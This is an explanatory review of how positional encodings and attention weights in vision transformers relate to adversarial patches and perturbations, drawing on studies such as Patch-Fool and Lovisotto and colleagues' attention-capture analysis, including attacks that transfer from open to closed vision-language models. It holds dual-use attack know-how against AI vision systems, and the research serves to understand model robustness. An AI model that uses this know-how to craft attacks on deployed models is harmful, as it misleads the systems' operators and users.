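# Can positional encodings and attention weights be used to place adversarial content where a vision transformer looks most?

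## How vision transformers locate and weigh parts of an image

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. A signal called the positional encoding marks where each square lies, and a computation called attention sets how much each square draws on every other. Vision transformers are now a standard tool for classifying images, and most AI models that answer questions about pictures contain one.

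Like other neural networks, vision transformers make mistakes when someone deliberately alters an image, which researchers call an adversarial alteration. Attention seems to help an attacker decide where to make the alteration, since a map of the attention weights shows which regions the model draws on most. The question is whether positional encodings and attention weights do help an attacker place adversarial content, and whether it matters that a model computes attention many times in parallel. Broadly, attention does help the attacker, but mostly because adversarial pixels can draw attention to wherever they are placed, and the choice of location matters less.

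### From pixels to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a vision transformer whose base-sized version can split a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. This gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 squares. Each square holds 256 pixels with three colour values each, which makes a list of 768 numbers. The model multiplies each list by the same learned matrix to produce a new vector, which in this version also happens to be 768 numbers long. This vector is called an image token, and it represents one square.

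The model adds a second vector to each image token that depends only on the square's place in the grid. It also puts one extra token, the class token, at the front of the sequence, so 197 tokens enter the first of twelve layers. The class token starts out the same for every photograph and is used to gather information from the other tokens.

In each layer, an attention step lets tokens exchange information, and then a small network processes each token separately. The model adds the output of each step to the token's existing value. After the last layer, a classifier uses only the class token, not the other 196.

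Information passes between tokens only in the attention steps, so an altered square in the corner of the photograph can change the answer only through attention. It can change how much other tokens attend to it or what information they receive from it.

### How attention weighs the tokens

Each layer of the base model runs twelve attention computations side by side, called attention heads. A head uses three learned matrices to make three shorter vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key sets how much of the second token's value flows to the first. In the notation of Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, slightly simplified, head number *h* computes

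$$A_h=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW_Q^h)(XW_K^h)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad \mathrm{head}_h(X)=A_h\,XW_V^h .$$

Here *X* is the table of tokens that enters the attention step, with 197 rows, one per token, of 768 numbers each. $W_Q^h$, $W_K^h$ and $W_V^h$ are the head's learned matrices for queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a query or key, 64 in the base model. The sign $\top$ swaps the rows and columns of the table of keys, so that the product holds one number for every pair of tokens. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps these numbers from growing too large. The resulting entry in row *i* and column *j* is the attention logit, the raw score of token *i*'s query against token *j*'s key. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total for the row, which gives $A_h$, a table of attention weights whose rows each sum to 1. The model then joins the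 outputs of the twelve heads end to end and multiplies them by one more learned matrix.

Each row of attention weights sums to 1, so one token's weight can rise only if others fall. Softmax weights grow exponentially with the logits, so a token with a high enough logit takes most of the total. If all 197 logits in a row are equal, every token gets about 0.5% of the attention. If one token's logit is 5 higher than the rest, it gets 43%, and if it is 10 higher, it gets 99%. Some newer designs limit these gaps between logits. *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), for example, rescales every query and key before multiplying them. This is meant to make training more stable, but it also caps the size of each logit, up to a learned scale.

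For one photograph, the base model produces 38,809 attention weights in each of its 144 heads, which are spread over twelve layers, for a total of about 5.6 million. Any statement about where the model "looks most" is a summary of these weights, and papers summarise them differently. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) takes a single layer and adds up the attention that each token receives from all tokens in all heads. It uses the fifth layer by default, because tokens in later layers have absorbed so much from their neighbours that they no longer clearly represent one square. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The paper has the model caption the picture and records the attention between the text and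 image tokens.

These attention maps can differ, and combining heads hides much of that difference. A region that gets 60% of the attention in one head and none in the other eleven averages 5%.

### Three ways to mark position

Attention by itself does not take order into account, so without a positional encoding, the model in the example would give the same answer for a photograph and for the same 196 squares in scrambled order. Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, compares the three common kinds of positional encoding, which differ in what the position signal is and where it enters the model.

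A learned absolute encoding is a table with one vector for each place in the grid. The model adds each vector to the image token at that place once, before the first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues chose this scheme. At the start of training, their vectors carry no information about rows and columns, so the model has to learn which places are neighbours. The table has a fixed size, so the model needs new vectors when a larger image yields more squares. They obtain these by interpolating between the old ones.

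A sinusoidal encoding is also added before the first layer, but its vectors come from a formula. Each vector contains the values of sine and cosine waves of different lengths at the square's coordinates. *Parabolic Positional Encoding* (2026) describes the usual extension to images, which uses half of the vector for each axis.

Rotary encoding leaves the tokens unchanged and instead rotates the queries and keys inside every attention step. It treats each query or key as a series of pairs of numbers, with each pair a point on a plane, and rotates each point by an angle that depends on the square's position. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) gives a formula in which half of the numbers rotate according to the column and half according to the row. Suppose that a query is in column *m*, a key is in column *n*, and a given pair rotates by an angle $\theta$ per column. The query's pair rotates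 by $m\theta$ and the key's by $n\theta$, so their dot product depends on position only through the difference $(n-m)\theta$. The attention head therefore receives the distance and direction between two squares, but not where either one is in the image.

Where a positional encoding enters the model affects what it can influence. A position vector added to the token embedding becomes part of the token, so it reaches the queries, keys and values, and the attention logits contain terms from both position and content. A rotary encoding is applied only to the queries and keys, but in every layer, whereas the added vector enters once. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) trace this difference through trained models in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*.

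### What current models use

Learned absolute encodings were the dominant choice for years. *ViT Registers and Fractal ViT* (2026) lists three widely used image models, OpenCLIP, DeiT-III and DINOv2, among those that kept them. Sinusoidal encodings are rarer. *A Circular Argument* (2025) lists encodings and the models that use them, and its only sinusoidal example is the original transformer, a language model, though image researchers do use a two-dimensional version.

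According to Mannes and colleagues, recent models have moved towards rotary encoding to improve accuracy and handle images larger than those in training. The DINO family, for example, switched from learned vectors in DINOv2 to rotary encoding in DINOv3, according to a comparison in *DINOv3* (2025). During training, DINOv3 also randomly stretches or shrinks the coordinate grid, so a square in a given place does not always get the same angles.

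Many developers have added rotary encoding without dropping the older kind. The encoders in Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), in the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) and in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) all combine rotary with absolute encodings. So does ViT-5. Wang and colleagues argue that a model with rotary encoding alone cannot tell an image from a copy in which the squares have swapped sides. That seems too strong, since a rotation registers the direction of an offset as well as its size, but it is true that a purely relative code gives no square a direct label such as "top left". Single schemes survive too. Qwen2.5-VL has only rotary encoding in its image encoder and InternVL3 only learned absolute vectors, as Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*

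In a vision-language model, position is encoded a second time when the language model assigns its own position numbers to the tokens it receives from the image encoder. The language model may also impose a reading order. Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026) point out in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* that the standard approach lets a token attend only to earlier tokens, even among image tokens, which have no natural order. Every later token can therefore attend to the top left square of the image, but no other image token can attend to the bottom right one. ZAYA1-VL-8B removes this restriction for image tokens and uses the rotary image encoder from Qwen2.5-VL.

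A few recent models have no separate image encoder. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 turns squares of 48 by 48 pixels into tokens with one matrix and adds an encoding of their coordinates, and the language model does the remaining processing. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, describe this as one of three current approaches. The other two are to start from a pretrained encoder, as most developers do, and to train an encoder from scratch together with the language model, as Kimi K3's developers did. Findings about attention in a classic image classifier may therefore apply better to some current systems than to others.

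### Two kinds of attack and two ways to score them

An adversarial patch is a small region whose pixels the attacker can set to any value to change the model's output. It is usually visible, like a sticker in the scene. In Fu and colleagues' main attack, the patch fills one of the image's 196 squares, or about 0.5% of its area. A bounded perturbation may cover the whole image, but no pixel can change by more than a set amount, so the result is hard to see. Kwak and colleagues set the limit at 16/255, meaning that each colour value can change by at most 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A patch attacker chooses where to place one small region, whereas a perturbation attacker can change every pixel and chooses where to concentrate the changes.

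Robust accuracy is the percentage of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Attack success rate is the percentage of attempts that produce the attacker's intended result. The two do not necessarily add up to 100%. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, but only 20 of them under attack. Robust accuracy is 20%, but the attack caused errors on 60 of the 80 images the model had classified correctly, a success rate of 75%. If the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer, the success rate could be far lower.

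When a model answers in sentences, researchers also have to define what counts as a successful attack. Kwak and colleagues choose a target description, have a language model rate how closely the caption of the attacked image matches it, and count a score above 0.5 as a success. The resulting success rate depends on the language model and the threshold, so it makes little sense to compare it with an image classifier's robust accuracy.

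### The three claims

Discussions of attention and adversarial attacks often run three claims together.

The hypothesis behind attention-guided placement is that regions that receive much attention in the unaltered image are better places to attack. A researcher can test this by varying only the location of the attack, keeping its size and the optimisation effort constant. But attention tends to fall on the main object, and even a plain grey square over a dog's face makes the dog harder to recognise. A fair test therefore has to separate the effect of the adversarial content from the effect of covering part of the object.

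In **attention capture**, adversarial content causes many tokens to attend to the region it occupies, however much attention that region had before. The attack optimises only the pixels, at a location chosen in advance. Lovisotto and colleagues use this setup and regard the choice of location as a separate step that one could add. A rise in attention during a successful attack may accompany the wrong answer without causing it, so the rise does not prove that the attack worked by capturing attention.

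The positional encoding itself could make a vision transformer easier to attack, for example by giving some places in the grid an advantage whatever the picture shows. Testing this requires changing the encoding while keeping the pixels the same, or comparing models that differ in little besides their encoding. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a central place may look powerful only because of what usually appears there.

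*Patch-Fool* shows why placement and capture need to be distinguished. Fu and colleagues pick the square that receives the most attention and then optimise its pixels partly to draw still more, so the strength of the complete attack cannot be used to separate the effects of placement and capture. The number of heads matters mainly for capture, which extra heads could make easier or harder. Adversarial content might dominate an extra head, or that head might continue to process the rest of the image undisturbed.

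### What each kind of access allows

An attacker's access to the target model determines which claims they can exploit. In a white-box setting, which Lovisotto and colleagues assume, the attacker can read the model's weights and internal values. In a black-box setting, the attacker cannot read them but may still use information from a public model. For example, Kwak and colleagues take their attention map from an open vision-language model and use it to attack closed ones.

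| Attacker's access | Attention-guided placement | Attention capture | Weakness in the positional encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels only | Possible with a map from another, public model | Possible if content built on a public model also works on the target | Only by choosing which position to occupy |
| Public weights | Possible with the target's own map | Possible by optimising pixels against the target's attention | Can search for favoured positions, but cannot change the encoding in someone else's running copy |
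| Intermediate tokens | Possible, though hardly needed | Possible without touching the pixels | Can shift, swap or delete position codes directly |
| Training data | Can try to teach the model to rely on a chosen region | Can try to teach the model to react to a chosen pattern | Can try to tie a wrong answer to a chosen place |

Mostly only researchers have access to a model's intermediate tokens. Cui and colleagues use this access to mirror the model's position codes without moving any pixels, which is a good way to find out what the codes do. But someone who can overwrite values inside a running model has simpler ways to corrupt its answer.

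An attacker who controls only pixels cannot edit a positional encoding. The model assigns the code for row 3, column 5 to whatever appears there, and the attacker can only choose whether to put content there. Even that choice is imprecise, because a region of 16 by 16 pixels that does not line up with the grid spreads over two or four squares. Many systems also resize the image first, and Gemma 4's encoders work with a maximum of 70 to 1,120 tokens, depending on the setting. As a result, the same sticker in the same photograph can land on different tokens with different position codes.

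## Theory: how position and content set attention, and how one patch can dominate it

A token's content and its position both affect its attention logits. When a model adds position codes to the tokens, we can separate the two contributions algebraically and see which parts of the logit can favour a grid position regardless of the image.

### The four parts of a logit

Write the token at place *i* as $c_i+p_i$, where $c_i$ comes from the pixels and $p_i$ is the position vector. Let $M=W_QW_K^{\top}$ combine the query and key matrices of one head. Multiplying out the score of query *i* against key *j* gives

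$$\ell_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big(\underbrace{c_iMc_j^{\top}}_{\text{content-content}}+\underbrace{c_iMp_j^{\top}}_{\text{content-position}}+\underbrace{p_iMc_j^{\top}}_{\text{position-content}}+\underbrace{p_iMp_j^{\top}}_{\text{position-position}}\Big).$$

*DeBERTa* (2020), a language-model paper, names these four components, and *Geometry without Position?* (Shi, Birsak and colleagues, 2026) writes out the same expansion for vision transformers.

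Suppose the query comes from a square showing a dog's ear. The content-content term can give a high score to other squares with fur, wherever they are. The content-position term can give a high score to squares just below the middle of the image, whatever they show, if the rest of the dog was usually there in the training photographs. The position-content term raises or lowers the score of certain content elsewhere, depending on where the ear square is. The position-position term links two places, such as each square and its right-hand neighbour, regardless of what either shows.

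Only the content-position and position-position terms contain the key's position without its content, so only they can favour a place whatever it contains. They may still favour a different place for each query, as in the right-hand neighbour example. A place attracts attention from the whole image only if its position vector matches something that most queries have in common. If $\bar{x}$ is the average token, the average advantage that place *j* has across queries, whatever it contains, is roughly $\bar{x}Mp_j^{\top}/\sqrt{d_k}$.

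Softmax turns this sum into a product, because $e^{a+b}=e^a e^b$. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) uses this to split the attention weights in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model, into a positional factor and a content factor. In some heads the positional factor is largest for nearby words, in some it falls slowly with distance, and in some it is about equal at all positions. A positional advantage of 1 in the logit multiplies a token's weight by about 2.7 before softmax rescales the row, so even a modest advantage has a clear effect when the content terms are small.

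Shi and colleagues argue that the position-position term dominates on average in vision transformers. They assume that content vectors average to roughly zero over tokens and images, so the two mixed terms tend to cancel. This could describe a head's average bias across images, but not its behaviour on a single image, where the content-content term may be much larger. The assumption is also doubtful. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that the inputs to attention typically do not average to zero, because the normalisation layer before each attention step adds learned offsets. If the content average is not zero, the content-position term also contributes to the head's average bias.

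The expansion is cleanest in the first layer. After that, each token mixes content and position from other patches, so we can't directly separate the two.

### Rotary encoding

Rotary encoding adds no position vector, so a logit has no separate positional terms. For one pair of numbers in the query, $(q_1,q_2)$, and the matching pair in the key, $(k_1,k_2)$, Shi and colleagues derive the contribution

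$$(q_1k_1+q_2k_2)\cos\varphi+(q_2k_1-q_1k_2)\sin\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the difference between the two rotation angles and depends only on the offset between the squares. Every product in this expression contains one number from the query and one from the key. If the key's numbers are all zero, its place in the grid contributes nothing. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) describes the contrast in the same way: additive encodings put content and position side by side in a sum, while rotary encoding multiplies the whole content interaction by a factor that depends on relative position.

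Rotary encoding can favor some locations over others. If all the queries share a common component, and all the keys do too, the formula produces a preference for certain offsets regardless of what the image shows. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026), a study of attention in robot-control models, cites earlier work in which learned components inside rotary encoding produce a U-shaped pattern of attention over the sequence.

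The edges of the image also affect how much attention a square receives. Suppose a head spreads each query's attention evenly over its own square and the immediate neighbours, including diagonal ones. A square well inside the grid receives one ninth of the attention of nine queries, which totals 1. A corner square receives a quarter of its own attention, a sixth from each of two edge squares and a ninth from one interior square, which totals 0.69. The corner therefore gets about 30% less attention than the middle, even though the rule refers only to relative position.

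### How large a lead one key needs

Position and content both act through the logit, so the next step is to work out how much logit an attacker needs. Suppose that a head gives all 197 tokens of the base model the same logit, and an attacker then raises one key's logit by $\delta$. The weight on that key becomes

$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta}+196}.$$

The key gets half of all attention when $e^{\delta} = 196$, a lead of about 5.3, and 99% when $e^{\delta} = 99 \times 196$, a lead of about 9.9.

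| Lead in the logit | Attention weight | Effect of a further 0.1 of logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | +0.05 percentage points |
| 2 | 3.6% | +0.35 points |
| 5.3 | 50% | +2.5 points |
| 9.9 | 99% | +0.1 points |

Using more tokens gives little protection. An image of 384 by 384 pixels yields 577 tokens instead of 197, which raises the lead needed for half of the attention only from 5.3 to 6.4. Protection is greater when the head already attends strongly to another token. If that token has a lead of 8 over the rest, the attacker's key needs a lead of about 8.1 to take half of the attention.

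Designs that cap the logits, such as ViT-5, also limit how far an attacker can raise one token's logit above the others. The cap applies in ordinary use too, so if no token's logit can be 5.3 higher than those of 196 equal rivals, the head cannot give that token half of its attention.

### Why gradients mostly miss the attention weights

Most white-box attacks follow a gradient: they compute how the model's error would change with each pixel, adjust the pixels slightly to increase the error, and repeat. A small change $dX$ in the tokens alters the output of a head in two ways, which the product rule separates:

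$$d(\mathrm{head})=(dA)\,XW_V+A\,(dX)\,W_V .$$

Only the attention weights *A* change in the first term, and only the values change in the second.

Lovisotto and colleagues measured the ratio of the first term to the second in the first six layers of several trained models, using one photograph. In the ViT and DeiT classifiers, the median over tokens and heads was between 0.027 and 0.066, so the route through the attention weights was typically about 20 times weaker than the route through the values. DETR, an object detector that puts a transformer on top of a convolutional network, had a higher ratio of 0.19 in its first layer. The ratio also rises towards the output of the classifiers. In the last layer of ViT-B, the base-sized model, its median over 100 images is about 0.25.

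The table above shows why. The slope of softmax is w(1 − w), where w is a token's attention weight, so it is tiny when the token has almost none of the attention or almost all of it. Lovisotto and colleagues emphasise the second case, in which softmax is saturated. But even when attention is spread equally over 197 tokens, the slope is only 0.005, so a token with almost no attention gives an attack very little gradient.

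As a result, an attack that follows the gradient of the classification error treats the attention weights almost as constants and works mainly through the values. Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that earlier studies probably overestimated the robustness of vision transformers, and they design attacks that target the logits, where softmax does not shrink the gradient. A low gradient does not predict the effect of a large change. A key whose lead grows from 0 to 10 dominates the head's attention, even though the first small increases barely change the weights.

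### What makes capture easy

To find out when such a takeover is possible, Lovisotto and colleagues replace the image with random tokens whose entries come from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The query matrix multiplies a token by $-w$ and the key matrix multiplies it by $w$, so the logit between tokens $x_j$ and $x_i$ is $-w^2\,x_j\cdot x_i/\sqrt{d}$, where *d* is the number of entries in a token. The attacker can change one token, by at most $\varepsilon$ in each entry, and succeeds if that token's key receives an attention weight of at least 0.99 from at least 95% of the queries.

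In their simulations, the attacker needs a smaller $\varepsilon$ when the weights are larger, when the tokens have more dimensions and when the inputs are further off-centre. The set-up is simple enough to see why. If $\mu$ is positive, a strong attack lowers every entry of the chosen token by $\varepsilon$. This raises its logit with an average query by

$$w^2\,\varepsilon\,\mu\,\sqrt{d}.$$

When *w* and $\mu$ both equal 1, lowering each entry by 1 adds about 8 to the logit with 64 dimensions and 16 with 256. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, which is meant to keep logits from growing with dimension, does not prevent this because the attacker's small changes all push the logit in the same direction, so their sum grows in proportion to *d*. Larger weights also help the attacker, but less than the factor $w^2$ suggests, because they widen the random spread among the other keys' logits.

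$\mu$ determines whether a single change to the attacked key can raise its score with nearly every query. If the inputs are centred on zero, moving the key closer to some queries takes it further from others. If the inputs are off-centre, the queries form one cluster and the keys form another, some distance away. All the queries then lie in roughly the same direction from the attacked key, so moving it that way raises its score with nearly all of them.

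Trained vision transformers appear to meet these conditions. Their queries and keys have many dimensions, and the learned offsets in the normalisation layers move the inputs off-centre. Many implementations also add separate constants to queries and keys, which has a similar effect. Lovisotto and colleagues measure the size of the weights by the largest singular value of $W_QW_K^{\top}$, the greatest factor by which this matrix can stretch a vector. They compare untrained models with ViT-B and DeiT-B, which share an architecture but were trained differently.

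| Layer | Random weights | ViT-B, trained | DeiT-B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 61 | 175 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 23 | 66 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 12 | 54 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 5.9 | 45 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 4.9 | 29 |
| 6 | 1.21 | 4.8 | 29 |

In the first layer, training therefore increases the possible amplification about 76-fold in ViT-B and about 219-fold in DeiT-B. The values fall with depth in both classifiers but rise in DETR's encoder from 7.9 in the first layer to 50 in the fifth.

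These numbers make capture plausible, but they don't predict how well an attack will work. A singular value describes the most favourable direction, and an attacker who controls pixels may not be able to push a token in exactly that direction. In the base model, an adversarial patch that fills one square sets all 768 numbers from which the model computes the image token, so the attacker has wide freedom in the first layer but influences later layers only indirectly. The singular values also don't show which of the two models is more vulnerable. DeiT-B has larger ones in all six layers, yet it withstood the strongest attacks in the same paper better than ViT-B did.

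### Why a high weight need not mean much influence

A token can capture most of the attention without controlling the model's answer. Each head outputs a sum of value vectors weighted by attention, so a token with a large weight but a very short value vector adds little. For example, a token with 60% of the attention and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06, while a token with 5% of the attention and a value vector of length 3 adds one of length 0.15.

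In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) showed that this happens in practice in BERT, a language model whose attention often goes to a separator token that marks the end of a passage. For each token, they measured the attention weight and the length of the value vector after multiplication by the head's part of the output matrix. For the separator, the two had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the more attention it received, the shorter its vector generally was. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. The separator contributed little to the output despite its large weights, which fits the idea that a head attends to the separator when there is no useful information to collect.

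Direction matters as well as length, since vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how much of a layer's output each token accounts for:

$$\text{contribution}_{ij}=A_{ij}\cdot\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\cdot\cos(v_j,o_i).$$

Here $o_i$ is the attention output for token *i*, and $v_j$ is token *j*'s value after the output matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, the attention weight alone explained 5.5% of the variance in contribution across all tokens. Leaving out the first token, which receives a lot of attention, raised this to 45%, and combining the weight with the direction raised it to 83%. Deleting the tokens ranked highest by contribution damaged the model's predictions more than deleting those ranked highest by the other measures. The tests covered only language models, but the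 formula also applies to vision transformers, which compute attention in the same way.

An adversarial token that takes 99% of a head's attention leaves only 1% for the rest of the image, so the head passes on almost nothing about the rest of the image, even if the adversarial token's own value is close to zero. Each token still keeps what it already contained, because the model adds the output of attention to the existing token. To push the model towards a particular wrong answer, the adversarial token also needs a value of the right size and direction. The same pixels determine both its key and its value, and the best pixels for one may not be the best for the other.

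### Attention sinks and registers

Trained transformers often concentrate attention on a few tokens, called attention sinks, even without an attack. In vision transformers, these tokens tend to lie in uninformative parts of the background, which makes attention maps a less reliable guide to what matters.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab et al., 2023) traced bright spots in attention maps to image tokens with unusually long vectors. In a 40-layer DINOv2 model, most image tokens had a length below 100 at the output, while 2.4% exceeded 150. These long tokens began to stand out around layer 15 and came from squares that closely resembled their neighbours, such as patches of plain sky or wall. They contained less information than other tokens about their own position and pixels, but more about the image as a whole. A simple classifier identified an aircraft's type 79% of the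 time from one of these tokens, compared with 17% from an ordinary one. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the model reuses redundant tokens to store global information.

They added a few extra tokens, called registers, which start from learned values and which the model discards at the end. This removed the long vectors from the image tokens and made the attention maps smoother. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) later achieved a similar effect without retraining, by editing the neurons that create the long vectors. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) notes that registers move the sink from the background to the added tokens rather than eliminating it.

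Other researchers have qualified this account. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on more models and confirmed that long-vector tokens were about 2.5 times as likely as others to lie in areas with little information. However, they also found such tokens in small models, where Darcet and colleagues had found none in their tests on DINOv2. They also found that in the large version of DINOv2, one token can dominate the attention map without having a long vector. They consider the cause of long-vector tokens unresolved. It is also not settled what these tokens store. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) associates registers with high-level concepts, but the long-vector image tokens more with structure and texture.

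The effects of content and position on where sinks form are easy to confuse. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) averaged the extreme activations of a vision transformer over the ImageNet validation images and found them concentrated at the edges of the picture. Either a preference for edge positions or a preference for plain background, which is most common at the edges, could produce this pattern. The paper favors the background explanation.

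*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) ranks the squares of an image by how closely their final tokens resemble the class token, which is a different measure from attention weight. In a base-sized model, the highest-ranked squares were mostly background. Covering more than half of the image, starting with the highest-ranked squares, did not reduce accuracy, but covering the lowest-ranked squares reduced it sharply. Registers removed the long vectors but not this bias. The top-ranked square lay on the object in 43% of images without registers and 42% with them. So a token can closely resemble the class token, the model's summary of the image, even when classification does not depend on the pixels in that token's square.

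The most direct evidence on how a token becomes a sink comes from vision-language models. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studied ten of them and counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times an even share of attention and lay outside the object in question. In four models that attend over the whole prompt and have strong sinks, these tokens received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image at the layer where they were strongest, but contributed only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. Removing the sinks changed accuracy by at most three percentage points.

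A token became a sink because of the direction of its key. The image sinks' keys pointed in the same direction as the key of the language model's existing text sink. When Zhang and colleagues gave the text sink's key to eight randomly chosen image tokens, those tokens took 91% to 97% of the attention within the image. With a random key of the same length, they took at most 9%. This shows attention capture in a real model, but the experiment changed internal values directly, so it does not establish that pixels alone could produce the same key.

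Some sinks do matter to the output. In Gemma 4, Zhang and colleagues found image sinks with values of ordinary size, and removing them changed the model's answers. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that even a sink with a small value can be useful. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sink's value points slightly against those of the other tokens and cancels some of the noise that builds up from many small attention weights. Shrinking that value towards zero made the model's predictions steadily worse. Heavy attention to a token therefore doesn't show whether the token matters to the output.

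### What follows for the choice of location

Lovisotto and colleagues show that one token can capture an attention head under conditions that trained models seem to meet. Their analysis cannot identify the best place for an adversarial patch, because the controlled setting has no grid and no image. All its tokens come from the same distribution, and "first" is only a label for the attacked token.

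The four-term expansion gives a reason to doubt that the attention map of the unaltered image identifies the best place for a patch either. An adversarial patch replaces the content of the square it covers. If the square received attention because it showed a dog's face, covering the face changes the content-content and position-content terms that produced this attention. Only the two terms that contain the key's position and not its content stay the same, and rotary encoding has no such separate terms. The same applies to an attention sink in a plain stretch of sky, because the patch replaces the plain content.

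For a bounded perturbation, the theory gives an argument for attention-guided placement. The original content largely survives, and the second term of the product rule, $A\,(dX)\,W_V$, multiplies each token's change by the attention the token already receives. If two tokens change by the same small amount, the one with ten times the attention weight passes on ten times as much within that layer. The argument is weaker for sinks, because normalisation before attention shrinks a given change roughly tenfold in a token whose vector is ten times as long. The argument also covers only small changes in one layer, while an actual perturbation passes through all of them.

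The softmax curve also suggests that a patch's location should matter most when the attack is weak or the patch is small, and less as the attack becomes strong enough to capture attention anywhere. For example, one location might add 1 more to the patch's logit than another. If the adversarial content alone gives the patch a logit lead of 4, the better location raises its attention weight from 22% to 43%. If that lead is 8.9, the weight rises only from 97% to 99%.

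## Experiments that compare patch locations in image classifiers

If a strong adversarial patch can capture attention from anywhere in the image, an attacker gains little by choosing its location carefully. Several research groups have tested this by running the same attack at different locations on vision transformers and on convolutional networks, an older design that uses small sliding filters instead of attention. Location mattered only slightly in the vision transformers but a great deal in the convolutional networks.

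### Random, salient and most-attended squares

*Patch-Fool* contains the most direct test. Fu and colleagues attacked 2,500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and let the attacker rewrite every pixel in one of the 196 squares. They chose the square at random, by gradient saliency or by the attention it received. Gradient saliency is the average size of the gradient over the square's pixels. For attention, they gave square *j* the score

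$$s_j^{(l)}=\sum_{h,i}a_j^{(l,h,i)},$$

where $a_j^{(l,h,i)}$ is the attention weight that token *i* gives to token *j* in head *h* of layer *l*. They then attacked the square with the highest score in layer 5. In this comparison they optimised the pixels only to increase the classification error and left out the extra term with which their full attack draws attention, so the method of choosing the square was the only difference.

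The table gives robust accuracies. The DeiT models are vision transformers of three sizes, with 5, 22 and 86 million parameters, and ResNet-50 is a convolutional network.

| Model | Random | Gradient saliency | Attention | Best guided choice against random | Standard error of that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 5.21% | 6.49% | 4.01% | 1.20 points | 0.59 |
| DeiT-S | 7.41% | 11.70% | 6.25% | 1.16 points | 0.71 |
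| DeiT-B | 24.76% | 24.67% | 22.12% | 2.64 points | 1.20 |
| ResNet-50 | 31.57% | 24.00% | – | 7.57 points | 1.26 |

Attacking the most-attended square was slightly more effective than the alternatives on all three vision transformers. DeiT-B classified 81.9% of unaltered images correctly. Attacking a random square lowered this to 24.8%, and attacking the most-attended square lowered it to 22.1%. Random placement therefore did about 96% of the damage that attention-guided placement did, and about 98% in the two smaller models. In ResNet-50, random placement did only about 85% of the damage that saliency-guided placement did.

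Fu and colleagues do not report the standard errors in the last column, but the sample size gives an estimate. If robust accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ come from two independent samples of *n* images, the standard error of their difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

Researchers usually want a gap of at least two standard errors before they rule out chance. The advantage of attention is 2.2 standard errors in DeiT-B, 2.0 in DeiT-Ti and 1.6 in DeiT-S, while the advantage of saliency in ResNet-50 is 6.0. If every attack used the same 2,500 images, as seems likely, the true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller, but the three DeiT results are also not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

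Fu and colleagues also tested which layer's attention to use, and the results are another reason for caution. With attention from layers 1 to 6, the robust accuracy of DeiT-B was 21.27%, 23.96%, 23.00%, 22.48%, 21.03% and 21.67%. Layers after the sixth generally gave weaker attacks. The spread among the first six layers is 2.9 points, more than the advantage of attention over random choice, and attention from layer 2 was barely better than random. The layer 5 result also differs from the 22.12% in the main comparison by 1.1 points, almost as much as the advantage of attention in DeiT-S and DeiT-Ti, and the paper does not explain why. Fu and colleagues cite this test as their reason for using layer 5, but the best of several noisy results tends to overstate how well that choice works.

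So choosing a square by attention probably helps, but only by a percentage point or two. The experiment may understate the value of a good location because the attack was so strong. In the two smaller models, even random placement left only 5% to 7% of images correctly classified, so a better location could not lower accuracy much further. When the attack could rewrite three squares, accuracy fell to 0.2% or less in every DeiT model, however the squares were chosen. Fu and colleagues also ran weaker versions, including one that left DeiT-S at 66.8% accuracy by changing each colour value in one square by at most 8 out of 255, but they report these only for squares chosen by attention.

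Gradient saliency worked poorly for choosing patch locations in the vision transformers. In DeiT-S, it did 4.3 points worse than random choice, a gap of about five standard errors. This may be partly because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, while this attack replaces everything in the square. That cannot be the full explanation, since saliency improved the attack on all three convolutional networks tested by 7.6 to 9.5 points.

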